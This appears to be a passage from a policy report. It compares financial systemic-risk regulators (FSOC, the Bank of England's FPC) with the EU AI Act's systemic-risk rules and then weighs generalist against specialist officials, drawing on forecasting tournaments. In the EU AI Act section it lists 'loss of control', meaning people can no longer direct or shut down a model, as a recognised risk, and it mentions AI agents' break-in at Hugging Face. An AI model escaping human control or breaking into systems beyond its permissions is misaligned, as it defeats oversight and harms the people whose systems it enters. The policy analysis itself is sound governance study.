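MetLife sued over its designation, and Judge Collyer (2016) rescinded it in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* because the council had departed from its own guidance without explanation and had refused to consider cost.

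Under the 2012 guidance, the council would look at six features of a company. Size, links to other firms and the difficulty of replacing its services would indicate how much damage its distress could do. Heavy borrowing, reliance on short-term funding and light regulation would indicate how vulnerable it was to distress. In MetLife's case, the council used all six only to judge the damage, not the likelihood of distress, and denied that this was a change.

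The guidance also required the council to show that the damage to the economy would be significant. The council instead added up what other firms had at stake. For example, it said that investors holding $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife could suffer losses, but it did not estimate how large the losses would be. Collyer responded that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." MetLife wanted the council to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, which lenders could keep if the company failed. The council replied that lenders who seized the collateral might sell it in a hurry and push down prices for everyone. This is the mechanism in the example of the ten banks, but the council did not estimate how large the effect would be.

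Collyer found that the council had assumed the damage it needed to demonstrate, not that MetLife was safe. The council had argued that estimating the likelihood of distress would set a standard that was "unduly high and falsely precise". This is a serious point, because there have been too few financial crises to calculate such a probability with confidence. But the council made its position harder to defend by not using another ground in the Dodd-Frank Act, which allows it to designate a company because of the nature, size or connections of its business. Collyer remarked that the council's reasoning fitted that ground.

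A regulator of any other shared danger could face the same difficulty in court. It would be imposing costs on a particular company today because of a disaster that might never happen, and a judge might ask it to estimate the damage and compare that with the cost.

### Firms or activities

The council has switched between targeting firms and targeting activities each time the White House has changed parties. The case for targeting activities is that a risky practice may be common among hundreds of companies, none of which would bring down the system alone. A rule on the practice also treats competitors equally and leaves the work to regulators who already know the business. Supporters of designating firms reply that some dangers come from how one company combines its activities, as happened at AIG, and that such a company may have no suitable regulator.

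| Guidance | Where the council starts | Cost-benefit test | A threat must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Individual firms | No | Do "significant damage" to the economy |
| 2019 | Activities | Yes | Do "severe damage" to the economy |
| 2023 | Whichever suits the risk | No | "Substantially impair" the system's ability to support the economy |
| 2026 (proposed) | Activities | Yes | Do "severe damage" to the economy |

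Under the March 2026 proposal, the council would also give a company time to fix a problem before designating it, and would treat obstacles to economic growth as a possible risk to stability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the council would look first at risky practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) reports that the plan would make it nearly impossible to place nonbanks under Federal Reserve supervision. In July the council was still working to finalise the guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

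The council has rarely used an approach based on activities, though such an approach could still be strict. GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the council had recommended stricter standards for an activity only once, in 2012, when it sought reform of money market funds. These funds take in savings that people can withdraw at short notice. The Securities and Exchange Commission tightened the rules in 2014, but investors rushed to withdraw again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to intervene. As of September 2023, the council had never used its separate power to designate payment and settlement activities.

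GAO thinks the Financial Stability Oversight Council's powers do not match its mission, partly because its recommendations are not binding. GAO also found that the council did not regularly check whether its own work was effective, according to CUCollaborate's *GAO*. The council is small, with an approved budget of $9.3 million for fiscal 2027 (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026), but staff at its member agencies do much of the monitoring.

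The council also disappointed when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Federal and state regulators already supervised the bank, so the council did not need to designate it. But the council was supposed to alert its members to such dangers before a rescue was needed, and the government guaranteed every deposit at the bank because it judged that the collapse could set off runs elsewhere.

### Britain's Financial Policy Committee

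Britain gave its equivalent body more power. Parliament put the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) inside the Bank of England in 2013 and told it to find systemic risks and remove or reduce them. Its members are senior Bank officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, outside experts and a non-voting Treasury representative.

The FPC can order the two main financial regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on mortgages. It can also make recommendations to them, and they must comply or explain publicly why they have not. It sets the countercyclical capital buffer itself. This is extra capital that banks build up in good times, and the FPC can cut the requirement in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses without lending less. At a rate of 2%, a bank whose British loans and other assets total £100 billion after weighting for risk needs £2 billion of extra capital.

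In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the FPC cut the buffer rate from 1% to zero, and the Bank estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending. British banks kept lending, but the Treasury was guaranteeing many business loans and the Bank was cutting interest rates at the same time, so nobody can say how much the buffer cut contributed.

The FPC has had failures too. In 2018 it drew attention to the risks of borrowing by financial firms other than banks, including pension funds. Many pension schemes had put money into funds that borrowed to buy government bonds. When bond prices fell sharply in September 2022, those funds had to sell bonds to repay lenders, which pushed prices down further. The Bank stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds over 13 trading days. The FPC had already seen the weakness, but the Pensions Regulator was responsible for the schemes,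 and most of the funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg. The FPC recommended a minimum level of resilience for the funds only after the crisis.

The Bank has since tried to find such weaknesses by simulating a crisis. In an exercise that ended in 2024, it asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock, then showed them the combined effect and asked again. Some investors were counting on loans that their banks did not intend to make. Examining one firm would not have revealed this, because each firm's plan looked reasonable on its own.

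### Whether system-wide tools reduce risk

Economists have studied the effects of these tools in some detail, mostly by comparing banks that a new rule affected strongly with banks it affected little. They can measure lending and house prices much better than the chance of a crisis.

Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) studied a Spanish rule that made banks set money aside in good years for losses in bad ones. They used records of individual loans to compare banks by how much the rule had made them save. In the crisis, an extra buffer equal to one percentage point of capital raised lending to firms by 9 percentage points, employment at those firms by 6 and their survival rate by 1. Yet Spain needed about €41 billion from other euro countries to rescue its banks in 2012, so the buffers, though they helped borrowers a good deal, were far too small for the property crash.

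Tighter rules on banks can also push lending elsewhere. Before 2008, British regulators set a separate capital requirement for each bank and changed it from time to time. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that banks lent less when their requirement rose, but that British branches of foreign banks, which these requirements did not cover, replaced about a third of the lost lending.

Limits on mortgages show a similar mix of results. In 2014 the FPC recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15% of each large lender's new mortgages. Using nationwide mortgage records, Peydró and colleagues found that the lenders most affected by the limit made fewer such loans, especially to people on low incomes. House prices rose more slowly in areas where those lenders were important, and those areas coped better when the market later weakened. Acharya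 and colleagues (2022) found that similar Irish limits slowed price growth in the hottest markets, but that the banks most affected took more risk in their securities holdings and their lending to companies.

Protection also has economic drawbacks. Richter, Schularick and Shim (2019) compared many countries and estimated that lowering the maximum mortgage, as a share of the home's value, by 10 percentage points reduces national output by 1.1% over four years. They chose cases based on policymakers' stated reasons, to avoid confusing the effect of a limit with the effect of the boom that prompted it. Araujo and colleagues (2020) combined more than 6,000 results from 58 studies and found a clear average effect on credit, a weaker one on house prices, and good evidence of leakage.

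System-wide tools can therefore measurably change what banks do. The evidence that they prevent crises is mostly indirect, because it relies on the well-supported belief that rapid credit growth makes crises more likely. The tools economists have tested also act on quantities such as capital and mortgage debt, and there are no comparable estimates for a regulator that tries to reduce secrecy or rivalry.

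### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk into three elements. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products and services that other companies build on the model.

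The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also add a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, which mainly concern documentation and copyright.

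A code of practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. It names four systemic risks that developers must always consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, which in the code means mainly that people can no longer direct or shut down a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

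The list covers several technologies, and the developer of a model has to think about biology as well as software. But the duties apply to only one class of models. Suppose a hundred banks use the same small program to decide who gets a loan, and a fault in it makes them all lend recklessly. A financial regulator would call that a systemic risk. The AI Act would not, because the program is not a general-purpose model and is far below the threshold. Another part of the act has rules for AI that judges people's creditworthiness, but they treat each system separately. A very large model with few users would probably be in the class that carries the duties from the day it went on sale.

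### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security and independent testing, and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data.

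*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. An open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models. The letter also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

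The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July tested whether the regulator could anticipate trouble. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, so the episode is little evidence of how well it uses them. It does show that the Office depends on developers to learn of incidents, much as FSOC depends on its members to act.

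A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The package also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people who have not consented. So the rules for the most advanced models are in force, but those that would cover the banks' faulty program are not. National enforcement was also late. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be its point of contact.

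### Whether the definition is too narrow

Hacker and colleagues argue that the act confuses the question of what counts as a systemic risk with the question of which companies should have extra duties. They think a risk becomes systemic because of its scale, the harm it does to groups or institutions, how hard it is to reverse, and the connections through which it spreads. An old or modest model can meet all four conditions. For example, image generators far behind the leading models have produced sexual images of real people on a large scale.

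Their framework places systemic risk at four levels. One widely used model may fail everywhere at once. Several models with similar training may make the same mistake, as when financial firms' software sells the same assets at the same time. A model built into a social network may spread harm through the network's recommendations. A model that police or public officials rely on may distort their decisions for years. The act's definition starts with the abilities of a single model, so it fits the last three levels poorly.

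They also expect odd results from tying the term to "the most advanced" models. An older model could drop out of the class as better ones appear, even if just as many people still use it. The reference to the EU market is also a problem, because widespread discrimination may do great harm without affecting trade much. They criticise the code of practice for leaving discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights off its list of four risks. The Commission's summary of the rules in August 2026 mentioned threats to fundamental rights alongside those four, so the Office may take a broader view than the code.

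Critics of the AI Act prefer the Digital Services Act, an EU law that imposes duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It counts illegal content, damage to elections and harm to children among systemic risks, whatever technology causes them. In January 2026, the European Commission used that law to investigate X over sexual images made with its AI tool, Grok. Defenders of the AI Act can cite the same investigation to argue that if another law already covers harm that spreads through platforms, the AI Act can concentrate on what only a model's developer can prevent.

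In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain why a law might single out the developer. Training gives a model its dangerous abilities, and every product built on the model inherits them. A regulator who looks at one product may never see these abilities. Of the twenty jurisdictions the paper covers, which exclude the United States and China, only the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. A general duty to prevent systemic risk would probably be weaker in practice, because each company could blame another.

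A narrow class also saves a regulator time. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, says the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The MetLife case supports her, because FSOC had to weigh at least ten factors for each company, spent 17 months on MetLife and then lost in court. The AI Office can start with a calculation of computing power, and the developer then has to argue that its model does not belong in the class.

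Hacker and colleagues accept most of these practical reasons. They would let the act limit its strictest duties by computing power, ability or company size, as long as it described this as a choice about enforcement and defined systemic risk separately. This would make the act clearer and other duties easier to add later. But renaming the class would not by itself protect anyone from the banks' faulty program, because the AI Act would still make nobody responsible for looking for risks across banks.

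The wording may also matter less than how firmly the Office applies it. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts in 2024, who broadly agreed that durable AI rules would depend more on enforcement than on scope or technical detail. The panel was small, included almost nobody from industry and gave its views before enforcement began. FSOC's history is stronger evidence. The Dodd-Frank Act gave FSOC a broad definition of risk, and its use of that definition has depended on who was in the White House.

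### What carries over from finance

The method that transfers most easily is to look for suppliers that many firms share. British regulators worried that banks depended on a few cloud-computing companies, none of which was a financial firm. A 2023 act of Parliament lets the Treasury name a supplier as critical to finance, and the financial regulators can then set rules for its services. A government could similarly ask hospitals, power companies and banks which AI models they rely on, or ask DNA suppliers which screening software they use. Rehearsals could transfer too. A regulator could ask fifty organisations what they would do if a popular model failed for all of them on the same morning, and find out how many planned to switch to the same replacement.

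Measurement is much harder to copy from finance to AI. Banks report many of their debts to each other, so a supervisor can estimate who would lose what if one of them failed. Even with such figures, FSOC could not convince a judge that MetLife's distress would damage the economy. Dependence on an AI model has no common unit. A hospital might use one for letters to patients or for decisions about their treatment, and a count of users would not distinguish the two. Capital also protects a bank against many kinds of loss, whereas the AI equivalents would be a backup supplier, a trained member of staff or a manual procedure, and each helps with only some failures.

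Finance also has a rescuer in the central bank, which can create money and lend it to sound banks or buy what everyone else is selling. A regulator can therefore miss a danger, as the FPC did with pension funds, without the whole system collapsing. Firms that expect a rescue may also take more risk, which is why Congress told FSOC to end the expectation of bailouts. There is no such remedy for a released pathogen or a stolen AI model. Vaccines and backup systems can limit the damage, but someone has to prepare them beforehand. A body that watched for shared dangers in biology or AI would therefore need the power to act on an early warning. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI evaluation bodies and found that governments have given almost none of them any power to act on their findings.

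## Whether governance bodies need generalists or specialists

The power to act on an early warning is of little use to officials who cannot tell a real warning from a false one. A government therefore has to decide whom to employ as well as what powers to grant. It need not reserve specialists for bodies that govern a single technology and generalists for bodies that govern shared drivers. A body with a broad mandate can employ specialists, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does, and career administrators can run a body with a narrow one.

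### What specialists contribute

Regulators learn most of what they know about a new technology from the companies that make it, so they need specialists to check what the companies tell them, as NASA's engineers did for America's road safety agency in the Toyota case. Specialists also know where a control would work. Someone familiar with laboratories, for example, will see that a rule on DNA suppliers doesn't cover benchtop synthesizers.

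Partridge (2025) argues in *Public sector expertise eroded by the rise of the generic official* that New Zealand's government has too few specialists. In 2022 its Treasury advertised for a senior analyst to lead its economic strategy team and said a background in economics was not essential. Partridge partly blames a lack of expertise for changes to consumer credit law that caused a credit crunch and later had to be softened. Industry experts had warned of trouble, but nobody inside government knew enough, or felt confident enough, to challenge the changes.

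Partridge writes for a think tank with business members, and he gives examples rather than a comparison with a country that kept its specialists. Lenders also complain about most new rules, but that is a reason to employ officials who understand lending, since others can only guess which complaints are sound.

Specialists may also find it easier to earn the trust of the people they regulate. Grama and Thomas, in *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome*, report a discussion at the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Aaron Maniam of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government said there that Singapore's top officials now stay longer in each post, and that the outsiders who deal with them have loved the change. This is one person's impression, but trust matters a great deal when regulators rely on people to admit mistakes, as they do in aviation's system for reporting near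 misses.

Trust can also go too far. An inspector who trained with the people she inspects, and may want to work for them later, could miss the same problems they do.

### What generalists contribute

A generalist's career does not depend on one industry or one department. At the same discussion, Maniam said that moving between jobs helps correct "turf-minded" decisions. Tamara Finkelstein, then head of the British civil service's policy profession, credited generalists with thinking about whole systems and fixing problems in a complicated political setting. In the AI-designed DNA order, for example, a generalist might be the one to notice that the AI regulator and the biological regulator each expect the other to act.

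Generalists may plausibly resist capture by an industry, but the evidence is mostly opinion like Maniam's. Generalists can also fall under an industry's influence because they cannot test what companies tell them and so believe the one with the best briefing.

A better-documented argument is that specialists can misread problems. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, examines a task force that the US Congress commissioned in 2020 to study a shared pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. Congress required the task force's twelve leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report explained in detail how to run the pool but spent only two paragraphs on the problem the pool was meant to solve, which was whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI. That is a question for economists, and Mittelsteadt cites market research suggesting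 that in most cases the cost does not keep them out.

His own answer is open to dispute, since few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but his complaint about the missing analysis is sound either way. The task force lacked an economist with real influence, although the Biden administration did add an economist and a policy expert as auxiliary staff. Since an economist is also a specialist, the example supports employing several kinds of specialist, with someone above them who can see which kind is missing.

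### Britain's long argument about the amateur

The British government has debated this question for more than 150 years. In 1854 the Northcote–Trevelyan report recommended that officials win their posts on merit and move easily between departments. Collins (2025), in *Is this really the ‘end of the generalist’?*, traces the British generalist to the idea of moving between departments. By 1918 a committee under Lord Haldane was asking officials to specialise in the work of their own departments.

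The most famous attack came fifty years later, in the Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968). The committee complained that Britain still admired the "gifted layman", who changed jobs every two or three years and took a practical view of any subject. It called this cult of the generalist obsolete at every level of the service. Its chapter *The Tasks of the Modern Civil Service* describes officials who had to advise on subjects they did not understand well enough, which could lead to bad policies and baffle the people those policies affected.

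The Fulton Committee defined specialists by their training, as doctors, engineers, economists and others who could have practised the same profession outside government. The British civil service had 106 economists in 1967, up from 19 in 1963. Specialists usually worked in a separate hierarchy from the administrators, who kept control of policy and money. A member of the committee's research team later recalled in the New Statesman that people summed up this arrangement as keeping the expert "on tap, but not on top". The service barred its 309 accountants from responsibility for financial control.

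The committee wanted administrators to specialise too, either in economic and financial work or in social policy. They would work alongside economists and engineers who kept up their professional skills, rather than be replaced by scientists. One member, Lord Simey, thought even this criticism unfair. He argued that the country needed general judgement as well as expertise, and that officials have to be able to explain things to ministers and members of parliament, who are not experts themselves.

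The Fulton Committee's single set of grades outlasted much of its plan for recruitment and training. Collins finds it almost perverse that the committee, having attacked generalists, designed these grades partly to help officials move between professional groups. Ministers and senior officials have announced the end of the generalist several times since. Brecknell (2016), in *Matt Hancock*, reports that Hancock, a Cabinet Office minister, declared the days of the gifted amateur over. Finkelstein made a similar announcement in February 2025. But Civil Service World's *Long live the generalist* reports that another minister, Francis Maude, had defended the generalist's skill at analysing problems and marshalling evidence a few years before Hancock's declaration. Collins thinks the generalist will survive as long as promotion rewards breadth.

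Grama and Thomas agree with Finkelstein that the old idea of the generalist is outdated. But they think traditional generalists were specialists in government itself. They knew how parliament worked, what ministers needed and how to get a decision through a complicated institution. Ortiz Casillas (2026) calls a similar skill "institutional expertise", the ability to get work done by navigating an administration's formal and informal rules and relationships. The Fulton Committee had also recognised the skill, but insisted that it was not enough without knowledge of the subject.

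Technical bodies can undervalue legal expertise. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council lost the MetLife case partly because it had departed from its own guidance without explaining why. A lawyer who knew how judges review agencies might have prevented that mistake, while more insurance experts probably would not have. An AI safety institute made up entirely of engineers would have the same weakness.

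### Whether staff prefer the regime that suits them

The people a government employs may also influence which regime it chooses. Trein, Lemke and Varone (2026), in *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors*, surveyed more than 190 organisations and individuals in France, Germany and Switzerland about the regulation of AI. Some were involved with AI in banking, health and social welfare, and others came from the newer field of AI policy.

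Trein and colleagues classified organizations as generalists if they were active in several policy sectors and as specialists if they worked mostly in one. By this definition, trade unions and public interest groups are generalists, while occupational associations and public administrations are specialists, regardless of what their staff studied at university.

They analysed the answers with Bayesian regression models. A regression estimates how one thing, such as support for a broad AI law, varies with another, such as the respondent's role. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for that relationship and revises the range using the data. The result shows how probable different sizes of effect are, rather than simply whether an effect exists.

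Generalists were more likely to support AI rules that cover all sectors, while specialists leaned towards separate rules for each. The difference was greatest over whether respondents' own field should come under a common framework. Support for that was much lower in fields with many specialists, such as health.

Trein and colleagues call their evidence "indicative", and there are good reasons for caution:

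- The sample is small. If the respondents were spread evenly over three countries and four fields, each combination would contain about 16 of them.
- Role and self-interest overlap. A doctors' association might oppose a general AI law because it would lose influence, however broad its members' outlook.
- The cause could run the other way, since people who like broad rules may choose to work for organisations with broad interests.
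- The respondents came from many organisations, so the survey does not show how the staff of one regulator would divide.

Two related papers come from the same project. Trein, Lemke and Varone, in *General or Sectoral Regulation?*, also used American data and found the same division, and respondents who considered AI an important issue were less keen on bringing sectors together. Trein and Varone (2026), in *Policy Integration for Realists*, report that many respondents valued a comprehensive approach, but most thought nobody could put it into practice and considered rules for each sector more realistic. Both papers appear to draw on much of the same survey, so they are not independent confirmation.

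These findings bear only indirectly on the choice between governing technologies and governing shared drivers, because a law that covers AI in every sector still covers only one technology. But the survey suggests that specialists are reluctant to have their field absorbed into a wider framework. If so, biosecurity officials would probably resist joining an integrated regime for all emerging technologies, much as the health respondents resisted a common framework for AI.

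The order in which a government makes its decisions would then matter. Ryan Calo proposed hiring robotics engineers before writing any rules. Those engineers would later advise on whether robotics needed its own regulator, and they might well conclude that it did. Staff at an office that works across technologies, such as Britain's Regulatory Innovation Office, might be just as likely to find problems that only such an office can solve. A minister who consulted only one of these groups could mistake an institutional preference for a technical judgement.

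### Why cross-cutting reforms tend to lose

Jann and Wegrich (2019), in *Generalists and specialists in executive politics*, explain officials' views by their position in an organisation rather than their training, so they would count a physicist who leaves a nuclear inspectorate to coordinate policy in the prime minister's office as a generalist. They argue that policy specialists hold the stronger position in government and can usually fend off reforms that cut across departments.

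Suppose a central office asks every department to list the suppliers it could not do without. The health department decides what counts as dependence, compiles the list and knows what it has left out, and the central office has to rely on that department's own staff to check it. The central office also has to prevail over every department, each of which is contesting only its own field. If it had an 80% chance of success with each of ten departments, and the results were independent, its chance of succeeding with all ten would be only about 11%.

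A body for the shared drivers of risk would be in a weaker position than the departments it dealt with, whoever worked there. It could hire biologists to check what the health department said, but the health department would still write the rules and run the services.

Jann and Wegrich argue from theories of policy and organisation, so their case explains why cross-cutting reforms fail more than it measures how often they do. Finance ministries are one exception, as they work across the whole of government and often get their way because other departments need their money. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can give regulators orders, and the proposed US biotechnology office would have a say over departments' budgets. A body with a broad remit can apparently overcome its disadvantage if it controls something the specialists need, and such powers may matter more than whom it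 hires.

### Who judges the future better

Some governance work depends on judging how likely an event is, and researchers have compared how well specialists and generalists do this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over roughly two decades. In his 2005 book, he reported that the experts did hardly better in their own fields than well-informed outsiders, and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. The best experts drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions, while those who explained everything by one big theory did worst. Since the two groups differed in how they thought, a specialist can belong to the better one.

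Tetlock later helped run forecasting tournaments for the American intelligence agencies. A small group of volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, did consistently better than the rest. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) compares the two groups by Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. When researchers combined individual forecasts, superforecasters scored 0.146 and regular forecasters 0.195.

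Those regular forecasters were other volunteers, so the scores do not show that superforecasters beat specialists. A popular claim that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30% began with a leak to a newspaper columnist. Much of the evidence for that claim is classified, and some of the analysts may have been answering questions outside their own fields.

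The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a more direct comparison between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They estimated the chance of human extinction and the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results, and the full study gives the figures for individual causes.

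| Chance by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

A government that trusted the experts would spend far more on prevention than one that trusted the superforecasters. A programme that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would lower it by 0.6 percentage points by the experts' estimate and 0.1 by the superforecasters'.

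The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, even though the gap in percentage points was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. The similar ratios and this tendency suggest that much of the disagreement came from a general outlook on disaster rather than from knowledge of any one technology.

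The experts were not a typical sample either. About 42% of them and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who already fear a catastrophe may be the most likely to spend months discussing one.

The estimates may also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates roughly a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because many had thought about the subject before, but had no test to show this.

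### How the forecasts compared with actual progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts. The percentages show the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved.

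| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, however. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median forecast was about 60 times too high and the superforecasters' about 32 times. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in all three areas, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon removal.

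Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, but Tetlock's political experts had also lost to similar rules. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) noted that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been strikingly regular over long periods, so any forecasting office should include extrapolation among its methods.

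From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment in forecasting progress on AI benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), professional superforecasters underestimated that progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to contribute. A regulator of a fast-moving technology may therefore need specialists less for their first guess than for how quickly they correct it.

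This evidence doesn't help a government decide whose view of extinction risk to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions about 2024 had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

The tournaments are also weak evidence about ordinary officials. Superforecasters are roughly the top 1.5% of people who volunteered for forecasting contests, selected for their record. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group in the 2022 tournament, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Having held six unrelated jobs does not show that a civil servant can forecast as well as a superforecaster. Officials also often have to work out what question to answer, whereas tournament questions are clear and have definite answers.

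### Who decides when a mixed team disagrees

The usual compromise is to employ both generalists and specialists and have them work together. The 2022 tournament partly tested this. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions and forecast again. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for being persuasive.

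The format may be partly to blame. Some participants later complained of anonymous teammates, hurried notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. A team that works in the same office for years could do better. But the tournament did show that mixing can help even without agreement, since the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

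An agency can use a median to estimate a risk, but it cannot half-approve an experiment. Someone has to make the decision, and the rule for making it may matter as much as the mix of people. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 applications for laboratory experiments, of which 10 are truly dangerous. A specialist wrongly approves 10% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the safe ones. A generalist, who knows less biology, makes these mistakes 20% and 15% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the expected results are:

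| Who decides | Dangerous experiments approved | Safe experiments refused |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist | 1 | about 50 |
| The generalist | 2 | about 149 |
| Both must approve | 0.2 | about 191 |
| Either may approve | 2.8 | about 7 |

The same two officials produce very different results depending on whether both must approve or either can. Requiring both makes sense if one mistake could start a pandemic, even though it blocks nearly a fifth of the safe work. Letting either approve makes sense where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. The benefit of two approvals depends on the officials making mistakes independently, which they won't if both rely on the same summary from the applicant.

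Another solution is to divide the questions. Specialists would estimate how likely a pathogen is to escape, and generalists who answer to ministers would decide whether the research is worth that risk. This division recognizes that expertise in biology gives nobody special authority to decide what risks the public should accept. In practice the two questions are hard to separate. Governments argue over the nuclear inspectors' threshold for plutonium because of the cost, for example, even though it looks like a matter for physicists.

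Pressure can also lead a specialist to decide as a manager would. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold because rubber seals might fail. NASA officials objected. The company's managers then talked among themselves, and one told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund dropped his opposition, the company approved the launch, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Lund was an engineer by training, but his position gave him other concerns, as Jann and Wegrich's theory would predict.

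After NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and its crew in 2003, investigators recommended that the agency create an independent technical authority. This authority would own the technical requirements, and nobody could waive one without its consent. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Managers would keep control of everything else. A regulator could copy this by letting its specialists block an approval that breaches a written safety requirement, while leaving other decisions to the head of the agency.

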